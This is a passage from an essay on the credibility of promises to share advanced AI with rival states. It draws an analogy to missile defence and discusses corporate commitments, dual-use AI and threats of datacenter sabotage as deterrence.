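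Many of these promises come from companies, which helps in one way, because American courts and officials can hold a company to its legal duties. According to Not For Private Gain, state attorneys general oversee the requirements they attached to OpenAI's restructuring. But those officials do not answer to people in other countries, and the US government can overrule OpenAI's promises to foreigners. Patell and Guest add that rivals may not see much difference between an American company and the American state. Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power. A Chinese leader who thinks this way would trust OpenAI's promise no more than Washington's.

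General AI is also useful in peacetime. A missile shield would have had no consumer market, but companies make money by selling AI to as many people as possible. This profit motive is the best reason to believe promises of wide access, because a company that gains from sharing needs no penalty to make it share. It is a weaker reason to expect cheap or equal access, and it does not apply to a capability that is worth more when its owner keeps it secret.

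The same usefulness makes a bargain between rivals harder. A country that agreed to stay behind in missile defense would have given up only that, but Goldstein and Salib point out that a country without advanced AI would also miss out on new medicines and economic growth. Nor can a country share only AI's civilian uses. As Dodge and Hochberg put it, the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing email at noon, and an inspector has nothing to count.

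The laggard may also be able to respond by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten cyberattacks, or even the bombing of datacenters, against any rival's AI project that seems likely to make the rival dominant. In the payoff example, this threat would make keeping the technology less valuable to the leader, even if the laggard built no AI of its own. But the laggard would have to act on uncertain intelligence before the leader became too strong, and a mistake could start a war. The threat gives the leader more reason to be cautious than it gives the laggard to trust the leader.

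Hendrycks and colleagues also think advanced AI could help its owner build a missile defense good enough to remove an adversary's ability to strike back. A government could keep all its promises to share AI's benefits, including medicines, chips and even model weights, without sharing that defense. The recipient would then face the same question Moscow did in 1986, which was whether to trust its rival to share the defense as well.
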